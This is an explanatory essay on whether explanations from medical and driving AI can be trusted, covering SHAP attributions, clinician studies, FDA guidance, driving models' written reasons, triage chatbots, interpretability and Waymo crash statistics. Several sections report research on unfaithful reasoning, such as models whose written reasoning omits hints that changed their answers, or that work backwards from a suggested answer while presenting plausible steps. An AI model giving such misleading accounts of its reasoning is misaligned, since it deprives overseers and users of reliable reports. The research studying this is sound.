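| Low pressure only | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Both signs | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Share of each sign | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Risk with pressure corrected | 0.2 | 0.4 |

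For a patient with both signs, either model would show the doctor a risk of 0.7, with equal shares for lactate and blood pressure. But if the patient's blood pressure returned to normal, the risk would fall to 0.2 in model A and to 0.4 in model B. A doctor who subtracted blood pressure's share from the total would expect 0.4, which is right only for model B. The shares are correct for both models, but because they are averages, the doctor can't use them to work out how the risk would change if one sign were treated.

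Even the correct answer would only describe how the model's score would change if its inputs were different. A drug that narrows the blood vessels can raise a patient's blood pressure without treating the infection. The score would fall because one of the model's inputs had improved, but the patient might be in nearly as much danger as before. To predict the drug's effect on the patient, a doctor needs a causal model of sepsis or a trial of the treatment.

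### Why attribution methods disagree

The example assumed that removing a sign means setting it to normal. Real inputs, such as a patient's age, often have no obvious neutral value, so a program has to substitute some other value, and different choices give the inputs different shares of the score.

Suppose a model ignores lactate and predicts a risk of 0.7 if blood pressure is low and 0.1 if it isn't. In the hospital's records, half the patients have both high lactate and low pressure and the other half have neither, so the average prediction is 0.4. For a patient with both signs, the shares must add up to 0.3, the difference between the patient's predicted risk and the average.

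One version of SHAP fills in a missing input with values from randomly chosen patients. Knowing the lactate then doesn't change the expected prediction, so pressure gets the full 0.3 and lactate gets zero. Another version uses only values that fit the inputs already known. High lactate then implies low pressure, so learning either one raises the expected prediction to 0.7, and each gets 0.15. Both calculations are correct. The first shows which inputs the model uses, and the second shows what the inputs reveal about its output. A nurse who saw "lactate: 0.15" could not tell that the model doesn't use lactate.

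Other methods differ more. Some fit a simple model to the learned model's outputs near the patient's values, and others measure how steeply the output changes with each input. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues compared six methods and found that they often disagreed about which inputs mattered most. Most of the data scientists they interviewed had seen such disagreements in their work and generally resolved them by rules of thumb, such as trusting a favourite method.

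A more basic limit applies even when everyone agrees on a method. In a 2024 paper, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved that any method that is both complete and linear, as SHAP is, can do no better than random guessing at some simple questions about sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks. One such question is whether a small increase in an input would raise or lower the output. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear means that the shares for the sum of two models are the sums of the shares for each model.

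A model whose only input is blood pressure shows why. If it predicts a risk of 0.7 at a patient's pressure of 90 and its average prediction over all patients is 0.4, completeness requires that blood pressure get a share of 0.3. At a pressure of 95, the model might predict 0.6 or 0.8, and the average could still be 0.4 if its predictions for other patients make up the difference. So you can't tell from the share whether the predicted risk would rise or fall if the patient's pressure increased.

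The theorems describe the worst case, and a model whose outputs change smoothly and in one direction will cause fewer problems. Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest choosing a specific question and testing the model directly to answer it. A hospital that wants to know how the score depends on blood pressure can change the pressure and run the model again, as we did with models A and B. For models with known inputs, this is often easier than computing Shapley values.

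### Equally accurate models, different patients

Models A and B can also be equally accurate. Suppose 30% of patients with low pressure alone have sepsis. Model A's prediction of 0.2 is too low by 0.1 and model B's 0.4 is too high by 0.1, so the two have the same average squared error. If the hospital sets the alert threshold at 0.3, model B will raise an alert for these patients and model A will not. An attribution can explain either model's score, but it can't explain why the hospital uses that model instead of the other.

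In *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks to predict whether an intensive care patient would be ready to come off a ventilator within the next hour. The only difference was that one network's training data included patients who had needed the breathing tube again within 48 hours. The networks' overall accuracy differed slightly, but they made opposite predictions for one patient. The network trained without those patients correctly predicted that the patient should stay on the ventilator, while the other predicted that the patient was ready to come off.

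To find out why, Jia and colleagues estimated how much each training example had helped or harmed the prediction for this patient. Three of the 15 most harmful examples were patients whose tube had come out too early or failed for another reason. Among the most influential failed cases, more harmed the prediction than helped it, so the researchers chose the network trained without them. Their diagnosis is plausible but rests on one test patient. Testing more patients would show whether the failed cases caused similar mistakes elsewhere.

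### Attributions as debugging tools

Jia and colleagues see explanations mainly as evidence for engineers and regulators before a system goes into use. They averaged their network's attributions over the whole dataset and compared the resulting ranking of inputs with medical knowledge. Sedation level and the amount of oxygen the patient needed ranked near the top, consistent with a standard checklist for removing ventilators, while ethnicity and gender had almost no influence. If gender had ranked first, they would have had reason to investigate.

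Attributions can be less reliable when engineers use them to check a model than when nurses use them to judge an alert. An engineer can run further tests on a suspicious result, so an occasional misleading share does little harm, but a nurse with one patient and a few minutes has to take the list as it is. Engineers looking at averaged attributions would probably have noticed a sepsis model's heavy reliance on antibiotic orders. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. The visits do predict death, but the model would make errors if the hospital changed when it called the priest.

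Jia and colleagues also searched for small changes to the inputs that would reverse a prediction. For one patient, the network recommended staying on the ventilator, and all three alternatives they found changed at least five inputs. They took this as a sign that the prediction was robust, though they would need to test many more patients to show that the network itself is robust. Each alternative included a successful trial of breathing without help, so it described a patient who was ready to come off the ventilator. A doctor can order such a trial but can't decide its result, which means the alternatives don't explain how to make this patient ready.

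They conclude that explanations are useful in a safety case but can't establish safety on their own. *Artificial intelligence explainability* (McDermid, Jia and colleagues, 2021), by the same group, adds that attributions describe a model without justifying it. An input has a large weight because that weight helped the model predict its training data. The people who chose the data and the balance between missed cases and false alarms have to justify those choices.

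### Experiments with clinicians

If explanations help clinicians catch a model's mistakes, they should do so when the explanation reveals the mistake. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the United States. Each participant read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Some cases came with predictions from a standard AI model and others from a deliberately biased one, which might, for example, predict pneumonia for anyone aged 80 or over. Randomly chosen participants also saw explanations, which were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

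Without AI, participants were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how this changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased model did far more harm than the standard model did good, and the heat maps did not significantly reduce the harm. The maps often highlighted parts of the image unrelated to the diagnosis, such as bones, so the participants could have noticed that something was wrong. Two-thirds of them did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, so training might help them use the maps better. They were also answering a survey, and might look more carefully at a real patient's X-ray.

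In another 2023 study, by Myura Nagendran and colleagues, 86 intensive care doctors chose doses of fluids and of drugs that raise blood pressure for a series of patients with sepsis. The doctors sometimes saw an AI suggestion, and sometimes also saw an explanation showing the inputs behind it. The suggestions changed what they prescribed, but adding the explanation had no further effect. How useful doctors found the explanations did not predict how much the explanations influenced their decisions.

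In 2024 the same group tracked the eye movements of 19 doctors in a simulated intensive care unit. Unsafe suggestions drew more attention than safe ones, but the doctors did not look noticeably longer at the explanations when the advice was unsafe. They seem to have recognized the danger from the suggestion itself and what they knew about the patient.

Explanations can also make people follow a model more closely, whether or not it is right. Drew Prinster and colleagues (2024) gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with AI advice. Some saw the relevant area marked on the image, while others saw a comparison with a typical earlier case. When the advice was correct, physicians were 92.8% accurate with the marked images and 85.3% accurate with the comparisons. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 23.6% and 26.1%, respectively.

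Sujeong Hur and colleagues (2025) tested SHAP with 63 doctors, who decided how much blood to order for operations, first without a model's advice and then with it. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the advice) to 1 (adopting it completely), the doctors averaged 0.50 with the advice alone, 0.61 with a SHAP chart added, and 0.73 with both the chart and a written clinical explanation. The study measured acceptance, which is beneficial only if the advice is good. If the same effect occurs with sepsis alerts, listing the contributing inputs could make nurses respond faster to true alerts but also make false ones harder to dismiss.

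### The right to review the basis of advice

US law gives makers of medical software a reason to explain the software's advice. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images or signals, which excludes products that estimate blood flow from a CT scan. It must also let professionals independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

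Hospitals have used many sepsis tools as general decision support without FDA review, according to MedCity News' *How Bayesian Health's Sepsis AI Tool Is Decreasing Alerts & Saving Lives* (2026). The FDA became stricter in 2022, when it clarified that software giving a risk score or the probability of a condition should be regulated as a device, MedTech Dive reports. The agency also considered urgency, because a person who has to act quickly is more likely to accept a recommendation without checking it.

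The FDA revised this guidance on 6 January 2026 and relaxed parts of it. For example, it no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation instead of several options, if only one is medically appropriate. Hackstadt's student essay on medical ethics, *Beyond Explainability*, criticises the change and argues that regulators should demand rigorous testing first. But the revised guidance still excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption, since the professional may not have time to review the basis for a recommendation. An alert that a patient may be developing sepsis is a clear example, and the FDA reviewed Bayesian Health's tool as a device almost four months after the revision.

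Even with unlimited time, a list of Shapley values would be a poor basis for independent review. A doctor who saw equal shares for lactate and blood pressure could not tell whether model A or model B had produced them, or whether 0.7 was a reasonable risk for the patient. The FDA's guidance asks for more, including a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of testing. A doctor could apply the rule behind the Saudi trial's three-sign alert without the software, by checking the patient's breathing, blood pressure and mental state. That would satisfy the purpose of the review, although the FDA might still regulate the alert because of its urgency.

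When software does not qualify for the exemption, the FDA examines its safety and performance but rarely has evidence about what happens to patients. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) summarises a review of 1,357 authorised devices that use AI. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, and researchers had evaluated only three by outcomes such as deaths, illness or readmission to hospital.

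## Driving and triage systems that give their reasons in words

A sepsis alert lists the inputs that raised a patient's score, and the nurse has to work out how they fit together. Some newer systems give a reason in a sentence instead. A driving model might plan a path to the right and add that a stopped truck is blocking the left side of the lane. A chatbot might tell someone with a stomach ache to see a doctor tomorrow, and say why. The same learned model produces both the decision and the sentence, and the decision may not depend on the sentence, even though the two together read like the deduction behind a braking rule, in which a decision follows from a premise about the world.

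### How a driving model learns to write reasons

Alpamayo is a family of driving models made by the chip company NVIDIA. Researchers call them vision-language-action models because they take in camera images, write text and then output a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the first of them works:

1. A language model receives the camera images and the car's recent movements.
2. It writes a short reason for what the car should do next.
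3. A second network takes the language model's internal values for the images, the movements and the reason. It outputs 64 pairs of numbers, an acceleration and a curvature for each tenth of a second.
4. Equations of motion convert these numbers into positions on the road.

The whole process takes 99 milliseconds, including 70 to write the reason. The second network uses the images as well as the reason, so the images can affect the path directly. The reason might affect the choice of path a lot, a little or not at all.

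NVIDIA taught the model to write reasons by having it imitate labels on about 700,000 clips of human driving. People labelled or checked a small share of these clips, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-5 labelled the rest. The labeller finds the moment about half a second before the driver brakes, turns or otherwise reacts, and lists anything in the preceding two seconds of video that might have influenced the driver, such as a pedestrian or a red light. The labeller then watches the next six seconds, picks the driver's decision from a fixed list and writes a sentence linking it to its causes. Restricting the causes to the earlier video prevents the labeller from citing something the driver could not yet have seen.

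Each label is an explanation written by someone who watched a recording, and nobody asked the drivers why they braked. A model that imitates the labels therefore learns to write what a sensible observer would say about the scene. Its sentences could be right about why a human would brake there without describing how the model planned its own path.

Imitation alone produced mismatches between the text and the planned path. In one example, the text called for the car to accelerate after stopping at a junction, but in the planned path the car stopped halfway and never moved on. NVIDIA therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs for a scene and training makes the best-scoring ones more likely. For part of the score, another large model grades how well the reason matches the label, from 0 to 5. A simple rule adds a point if the text and the path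 describe the same manoeuvre. The rest of the score rewards safe, smooth paths close to the human driver's. The results below are for a small version of the model.

| Training | Grade for the reason | Agreement of reason and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Reward for the reason | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Rewards for the reason and agreement | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
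| Rewards for the reason, agreement and safety | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

When NVIDIA rewarded a model only for the reasons it gave, the reasons improved but agreed less with the path the model took. Anyone judging by the written reasons would have preferred this version, even though its reasons were a worse guide to its driving.

Learning to write reasons improved the model's driving. In difficult scenes, the best of its six predicted paths was on average 0.87 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.99 metres for a model trained on paths alone. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of runs instead of 17%. But this improvement doesn't show that the reasons explain the model's decisions, because practice at writing them may just have taught the network to extract more useful information from the images.

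### What makes a written reason faithful

The agreement score measures only whether the text matches the path. A reason is faithful only if it describes what produced the path, which involves two separate conditions. Let x be the inputs, c the written reason and a the action, so that a = f(x, c).

- The action depends on the reason. If the meaning of c changes while x stays the same, a changes to match.
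- The reason tracks the inputs that matter. If a change in x alters a, then c reflects that change.

The reason a driving model writes could determine what the car does and still leave out what led the model to write it. Suppose a picture of a child on a billboard leads the model to write "slowing for traffic", and the car slows because of that text. The written reason doesn't mention the billboard.

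Researchers have developed tests of both conditions for ordinary language models. One test is to plant a hint and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice questions after a series of examples in which the correct answer was always A. This lowered the models' accuracy by as much as 36%, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length before answering. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

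Another test is to edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. Also in 2023, Tamera Lanham and colleagues cut models' reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it or replaced it with dots. On some tasks the answers often changed. On others they hardly ever did, which suggests that those answers did not depend on the written reasoning. On most of the tasks, larger models' answers depended on it less than smaller models' did.

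Written reasoning can still be useful when a model fails to mention a hint. In August 2025 the evaluation group METR tested models with hints that took several steps of working to exploit, and the models nearly always wrote out that working. Text seems most informative when a model can't reach the answer without it. Drivers and driving models, however, can often choose a path without writing anything down.

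### Changing the reason and watching the path

In *VLADriveBench* (June 2026), Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber ran three driving models in a simulator and replaced each model's written reason while keeping everything else the same. To check the method, they first removed each model's own reason and put it back, which changed nothing.

On an empty simulated city street, researchers kept giving Alpamayo-1.5, a later version of NVIDIA's model, text about a car in the way. After 5.9 seconds, the car had travelled 20 metres less than it did with the model's own reasons. With text about a pedestrian, it travelled 15 metres less. The researchers then placed an obstacle in the road and gave the model text describing the road as clear. With the model's own reasons, the car always stopped. With the false text, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the centre in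 three out of four. When the obstacle was a stopped car filling the lane, the false text had no effect.

Alpamayo-1.5's path therefore depends on what its text means, at least in some scenes. Nguyen and colleagues caution that these effects are probably upper limits, because the model learned from real video and the simulator's unfamiliar images may have made it rely more on the text. The older Alpamayo-R1 responded one-fifth to one-third as strongly. The researchers attribute the difference to the newer model's reinforcement learning, though that model also had a stronger language model and more training data.

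ORION, a driving model by another group, produced text that agreed with its driving more often than Alpamayo's did in most situations. To test whether the meaning of the text mattered, the researchers took a reason that had made ORION brake and inserted it at every step of a drive. This shortened the planned path by 0.44 metres on average, and inserting the same words in random order shortened it by 0.43. Repeating the single word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres. The meaning of the sentence therefore seems to have had no part in slowing the car, though a passenger who read it and felt the car slow down would naturally assume that the stated reason was the cause.

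Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a similar test on recordings of real driving. Any change of wording can disturb a model slightly, so they subtracted the effect of a harmless paraphrase:

effect of an edit = (shift in the path after the edit) − (shift after a paraphrase)

For comparison, they also measured how far the path moved when they blanked out the cameras. The table gives the average shifts in metres for Alpamayo-1.5 and AutoVLA, which has a different design, on the same 349 driving events.

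| Change | Alpamayo-1.5 | AutoVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the reason | 0.005 | 0.667 |
| Replace it with meaningless filler | 0.098 | 0.440 |
| Insert a decision from another scene | 0.475 | 0.112 |
| Rewrite it with a different decision | 0.639 | 0.261 |
| Blank the cameras | 3.28 | 2.58 |

Rewriting the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's stated reason moves its planned path about a fifth as much as blanking the cameras does. Deleting the reason moves the path only half a centimetre more than paraphrasing it does. So a false reason can change the path, but the model plans nearly the same path without a reason. AutoVLA's path, by contrast, depends more on whether normal text is present than on what the text means.

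Manalu and colleagues also compared the direction stated in each unedited reason with the side on which the planned path ended. For Alpamayo-1.5, the two matched in 71 of 155 cases, slightly below chance. This measure may understate agreement, because a car that nudges right on a road bending left can still end up on the left. For AutoVLA, they matched in 66 of 74 cases on the same recordings. AutoVLA's text, like ORION's, agrees well with its driving but has little influence on it.

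Finally, the researchers used image-editing software to erase the object that a reason had named, then let the model write a new reason and plan a new path. The new reasons never mentioned the missing object, which suggests that the text responds to the images. But the path did not always change with the reason. In one case, Alpamayo-1.5's reason changed from nudging right around a truck to nudging left because of another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

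A third group got a result that seems to conflict with these. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasons with others that called for contradictory manoeuvres, and the path did not change. They tried this on only one scene, however. A toy planner shows how the text could matter in one scene and not in another. Suppose it brakes whenever

0.7v + 0.3t > 0.5

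where v is how clearly the cameras show an obstacle, from 0 to 1, and t is 1 if the reason calls for braking and 0 if it doesn't.

- A stopped car fills the lane, so v = 1. The total is 1.0 if the text calls for braking and 0.7 if it doesn't. The planner brakes either way.
- A pedestrian stands by the kerb, and v = 0.5. The total is 0.65 with text that calls for braking and 0.35 without it, so the text decides.

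In both scenes the planner might write a true sentence about the obstacle and then brake, but a different sentence would have changed its action only in the scene with the pedestrian. Faithfulness can therefore vary from scene to scene, so engineers can't measure it once for a model and then assume it. To test the reason the planner gave before a crash, investigators would have to edit that reason in the same scene and run the planner again, which they can do if they have the model and its recorded inputs.

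Chembu and colleagues also asked models which things in a scene were affecting the car and what would happen if those things changed. Alpamayo-1.5 answered 37% of the questions correctly, below the 46% expected from guessing. The general-purpose model with the same language backbone got 71%. Answers in the wrong format counted as errors, which may explain some of the gap. Across 13 models, higher scores on these questions were not associated with more accurate driving.

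### Forcing the planner to use its stated concepts

Researchers at MIT and the robotaxi company Motional tried to build in the connection that these tests are meant to detect. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* describes their method, CW-Net, which *Nature* published on 2 September 2026. They insert a module into the middle of a learned planner to convert the planner's internal summary of the scene into concepts such as "close to cyclist". The last part of the planner must use those concepts to choose a path. The researchers trained the module on 130 million labelled scenes and trained it to reproduce the original planner's driving.

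Tomov (2026), one of the Motional researchers, gives an example in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* of when people need such an explanation. A car brakes to a halt on a clear road, and the people inside can't tell whether it has detected a hazard or malfunctioned.

On a private track, a test car repeatedly stopped when approaching a cyclist. The safety driver assumed that the car had detected the cyclist, but the concepts showed that it hadn't. The planner had chosen a path that would have caused a collision, and a separate emergency braking procedure had stopped the car at the last moment. A driver who knows this can slow down or take over earlier, and an engineer knows what to repair. In online studies with scenes from Las Vegas, the explanations also helped ordinary people predict what a car would do.

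In the experiments with doctors and X-ray heat maps, explanations did little to help the doctors notice that a model was biased. The cyclist explanation may have worked better because it contradicted something specific that the driver believed, and because the driver could check it by looking at the cyclist.

CW-Net's guarantee covers only the step from concepts to path. If the module outputs "close to cyclist", investigators know that the planner had to use that concept. They still don't know which features of the sensor data led to it, just as nobody could explain why Uber's classifier chose "bicycle" in Tempe. The explanation also can't include a cause for which the researchers supplied no concept.

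### Chatbots that advise how urgently to seek care

A triage chatbot gets its description of the patient in words, so it doesn't need to recognise anything in an image. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its health tool for the general public, in January 2026. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes the tool's first independent safety test, which *Nature Medicine* published on 23 February.

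In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) used 60 written cases from 21 areas of medicine. Three doctors independently rated each case as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or an emergency (AAFP, *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*). The researchers then gave ChatGPT Health each case under 16 conditions, varying details such as the patient's race and gender, and collected 960 responses.

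ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency, but its advice was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies and too urgent in 65% of non-urgent cases. It recognised strokes and severe allergic reactions, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get checked within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. Ramaswamy says in Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* that the tool struggled when the danger was not immediately obvious.

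The 52% may depend on few cases. If the 60 cases were spread evenly over the four levels, only 15 would be emergencies, and getting eight wrong under every condition would give a rate of 53%. The test also used prepared descriptions, while a real patient might answer follow-up questions or leave out something important. OpenAI has released newer models since, so the rate could be quite different now.

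Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that the tool sometimes identified signs of serious danger in its written analysis but still recommended waiting or making a routine appointment. For one patient with symptoms of early respiratory failure, it described the danger but advised waiting.

There are at least two possible reasons for this. The text may have had little influence on the advice, as with ORION's reasons and its braking. Or the advice may have depended on the text, but the model gave the danger too little weight. We can't tell these apart from the responses alone. A researcher with access to the model could rewrite the analysis to make the danger sound greater or smaller and check whether the advice changed.

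epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) reports that less urgent advice was much more likely when a case description played down the symptoms (odds ratio 11.7). An odds ratio that large would raise a 10% chance of less urgent advice to about 57%, a bigger effect than the wording should have had. Race and gender had no significant effect. Changing the description in this way is close to a planted-hint test, and the next step would be to count how often the written reasons mentioned the reassurance when it had changed the advice. If they seldom did, a reader would see a list of medical findings and not know that a casual "it's probably nothing" had changed the advice.

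Written reasons can be useful here even if they don't reflect how the model reached its decision. Anyone who reads that a patient may be going into respiratory failure, and then reads advice to wait, can see the contradiction. A program could check for such contradictions, for example by sending the user to emergency care whenever the written reasons include a condition on a fixed list. It would miss emergencies that were missing from the written reasons.

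### Tracing a diagnosis inside a network

All of these tests examine only the model's inputs, text and outputs. Another approach is to study the computation inside the model. The International AI Safety Report, which about a hundred experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded in January 2025 that developers still understood little about how their general-purpose models work. Two months later, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers, including one to a medical question.

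The researchers expected each of the network's units to respond to a mixture of unrelated things, so they could not interpret the network directly. Instead, they trained a substitute for part of it, made of about 30 million "features" that each tend to respond to something a person can recognise. For a given prompt, they then worked out which features influenced which others.

The prompt described a woman who was 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly abnormal liver tests. It asked which other symptom a doctor should ask about if only one more question were possible. The model answered "visual disturbances". The trace had four stages:

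1. Features for pregnancy, the pain, the headache, the blood pressure and the liver tests became active.
2. Together they activated features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. They activated features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders more weakly.
3. The pre-eclampsia features activated features for its other signs, including visual disturbances and protein in the urine.
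4. The features for visual disturbances led to the answer.

The word "pre-eclampsia" was in neither the question nor the answer. To test the trace, the researchers suppressed the pre-eclampsia features in the original model. The model then suggested asking about a loss of appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. This is good evidence that an internal diagnosis influenced the answer, because changing the diagnosis changed the answer in a way that makes medical sense. A doctor would recognise the reasoning and could dispute a step in it.

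But Anthropic acknowledged that the method captured only a fraction of the network's computation, even for short prompts. The substitute does not exactly reproduce the original network, so the researchers added error terms for the difference, which they could not interpret. The method also doesn't explain attention, the mechanism that determines which earlier words the network uses. The researchers then simplified the computation to four stages by discarding weaker influences and grouping related features by hand. Anthropic also said that understanding one trace took a few hours. The method gave the researchers satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the published examples are successful cases.

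Tracing can also show when a written explanation is wrong. In another example, the researchers gave the model a calculation involving a cosine, which it could not work out, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model wrote out steps that led to 4, but according to the trace, it had worked backwards from the suggested answer to find an intermediate value that would produce it. A planted-hint test would have shown that the suggestion affected the answer, but not how the model had used it.

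More recent work casts doubt on the need for a substitute. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that a network's own units, called neurons, are mostly understandable. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations count separately. In November, Anthropic's *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once.

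If this holds for other models, researchers could trace an answer through the network itself, without a substitute model or error terms to cover the substitute's mistakes. They would still have to explain how the neurons combine. If an answer depended on 1,000 neurons, about 100 of them would have no single main job at Cammarata's rate, and knowing the jobs of the other 900 would not show which of them had mattered or why. Someone would then have to shorten the explanation enough for a doctor or an investigator to use, and show that the shorter version was still faithful to what the network did.

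None of this research yet completely explains a single safety-critical output. The pre-eclampsia trace probably comes closest, but it starts from findings that a person had already put into words and covers only part of the computation that follows. A complete explanation of one of Alpamayo's paths would have to show how the pixels led to "stopped truck", how much the images and the sentence each contributed to the path, and why the planner chose those 64 accelerations and curvatures. The equations of motion are enough to calculate where the car would go from those values.

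## Driverless mileage: a safety record in place of an explanation

Even if nobody can fully explain how a driving model produced its path, a passenger might still trust the car because of how it has driven so far. Waymo, whose driverless taxis rely heavily on learned models, uses its mileage to make this argument. Its cars have driven much further than one person could in a lifetime and have injured far fewer people than human drivers would have over the same distance.

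### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. That is about 182 crashes, 82% fewer than the 1,023 expected of human drivers over the same distance. About 3 crashes seriously injured or killed someone, compared with an expected 58. Seven injured pedestrians, presumably including the Santa Monica collision, compared with an expected 93 or so.

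The count includes crashes that other people caused. Waymo bases the human rate on police records and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties, leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes. It also raises the human rate because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 0.68 × 3.77 = 2.56, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%.

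Chance matters less than these choices. With 182 crashes, the 95% confidence interval for Waymo's rate is about 0.58 to 0.78 crashes per million miles, far below either human figure.

Outside checks are valuable, since Epic's sepsis model did much worse in Michigan than the company had reported. IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers, published its own comparison of Waymo and human drivers in July 2026. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports overall rates of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for people, over about 50 million driverless miles. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and only 35% lower in San Francisco.

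Waymo itself reports 71%, 65% and 90% fewer injury crashes in those cities. The two studies roughly agree on Phoenix and Los Angeles but differ widely on San Francisco. They may have counted different kinds of crash, or compared the cars with different groups of drivers. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so its San Francisco result depends heavily on whether the higher rate is accurate.

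Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data are much harder to sort through for driverless cars than for human drivers. According to Quartz (2026), analysts object that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The human average also includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on traffic as it is, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. On old cars, it cites a 25-million-mile study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than people driving models from 2018 to 2021.

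The safety record also reflects the whole service, not just its software. Remote staff give the cars information in confusing situations, and the company decides where and when the cars drive.

The difference in injury crashes would disappear only if Waymo had overestimated the human rate more than fivefold. None of these objections implies an error nearly that large, so there is strong evidence that its cars cause fewer injuries on city streets.

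### Deaths and the 3/n rule

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so it takes many more miles to measure them. Suppose that fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of r per mile. The probability of having none in n miles is e^(−rn). If r is large, a clean record would be an unlikely piece of luck. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that luck has a probability of only 5%:

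e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

US roads had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. A driverless fleet would have to drive 250 million miles (3/0.000000012) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation got 275 million miles in 2016 because they used a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

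Waymo has passed 250 million miles, and some of its cars have been involved in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles that included an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. That September, a motorcyclist in Tempe ran into the back of a Waymo, and another car then struck and killed him. Each fatal crash increases the mileage required for a comparison with human drivers, even if the driverless car was standing still, because the fatality rate for human drivers includes such crashes too.

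| Fatal crashes so far | 95% upper bound on the rate | Miles needed to match 1.2 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 250 million |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 395 million |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 525 million |
| 3 | 7.8/n | 646 million |

With two fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on Waymo's fatal-crash rate is 2.3 per 100 million miles, almost twice the human rate of 1.2. The comparison is also rough, because the human rate is based on people killed rather than cars in fatal crashes, and it covers every kind of road. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to judge deaths separately.

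### Why aviation doesn't rely on mileage

Airliners have to meet a far stricter standard. In 2022, the risk of dying on a commercial jet was 0.11 per million flights. The National Academies equate this to taking one flight a day for about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. To keep the risk this low, regulators expect any one system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours.

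By the 3/n rule, showing through experience alone that failures occur at most once per billion hours would take 3 billion hours without a failure. If Waymo's cars averaged 15 mph, their 271.3 million miles took about 18 million hours. They would have to drive 166 times as far without a failure to show this. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA pointed out the same problem for flight software in 1993.

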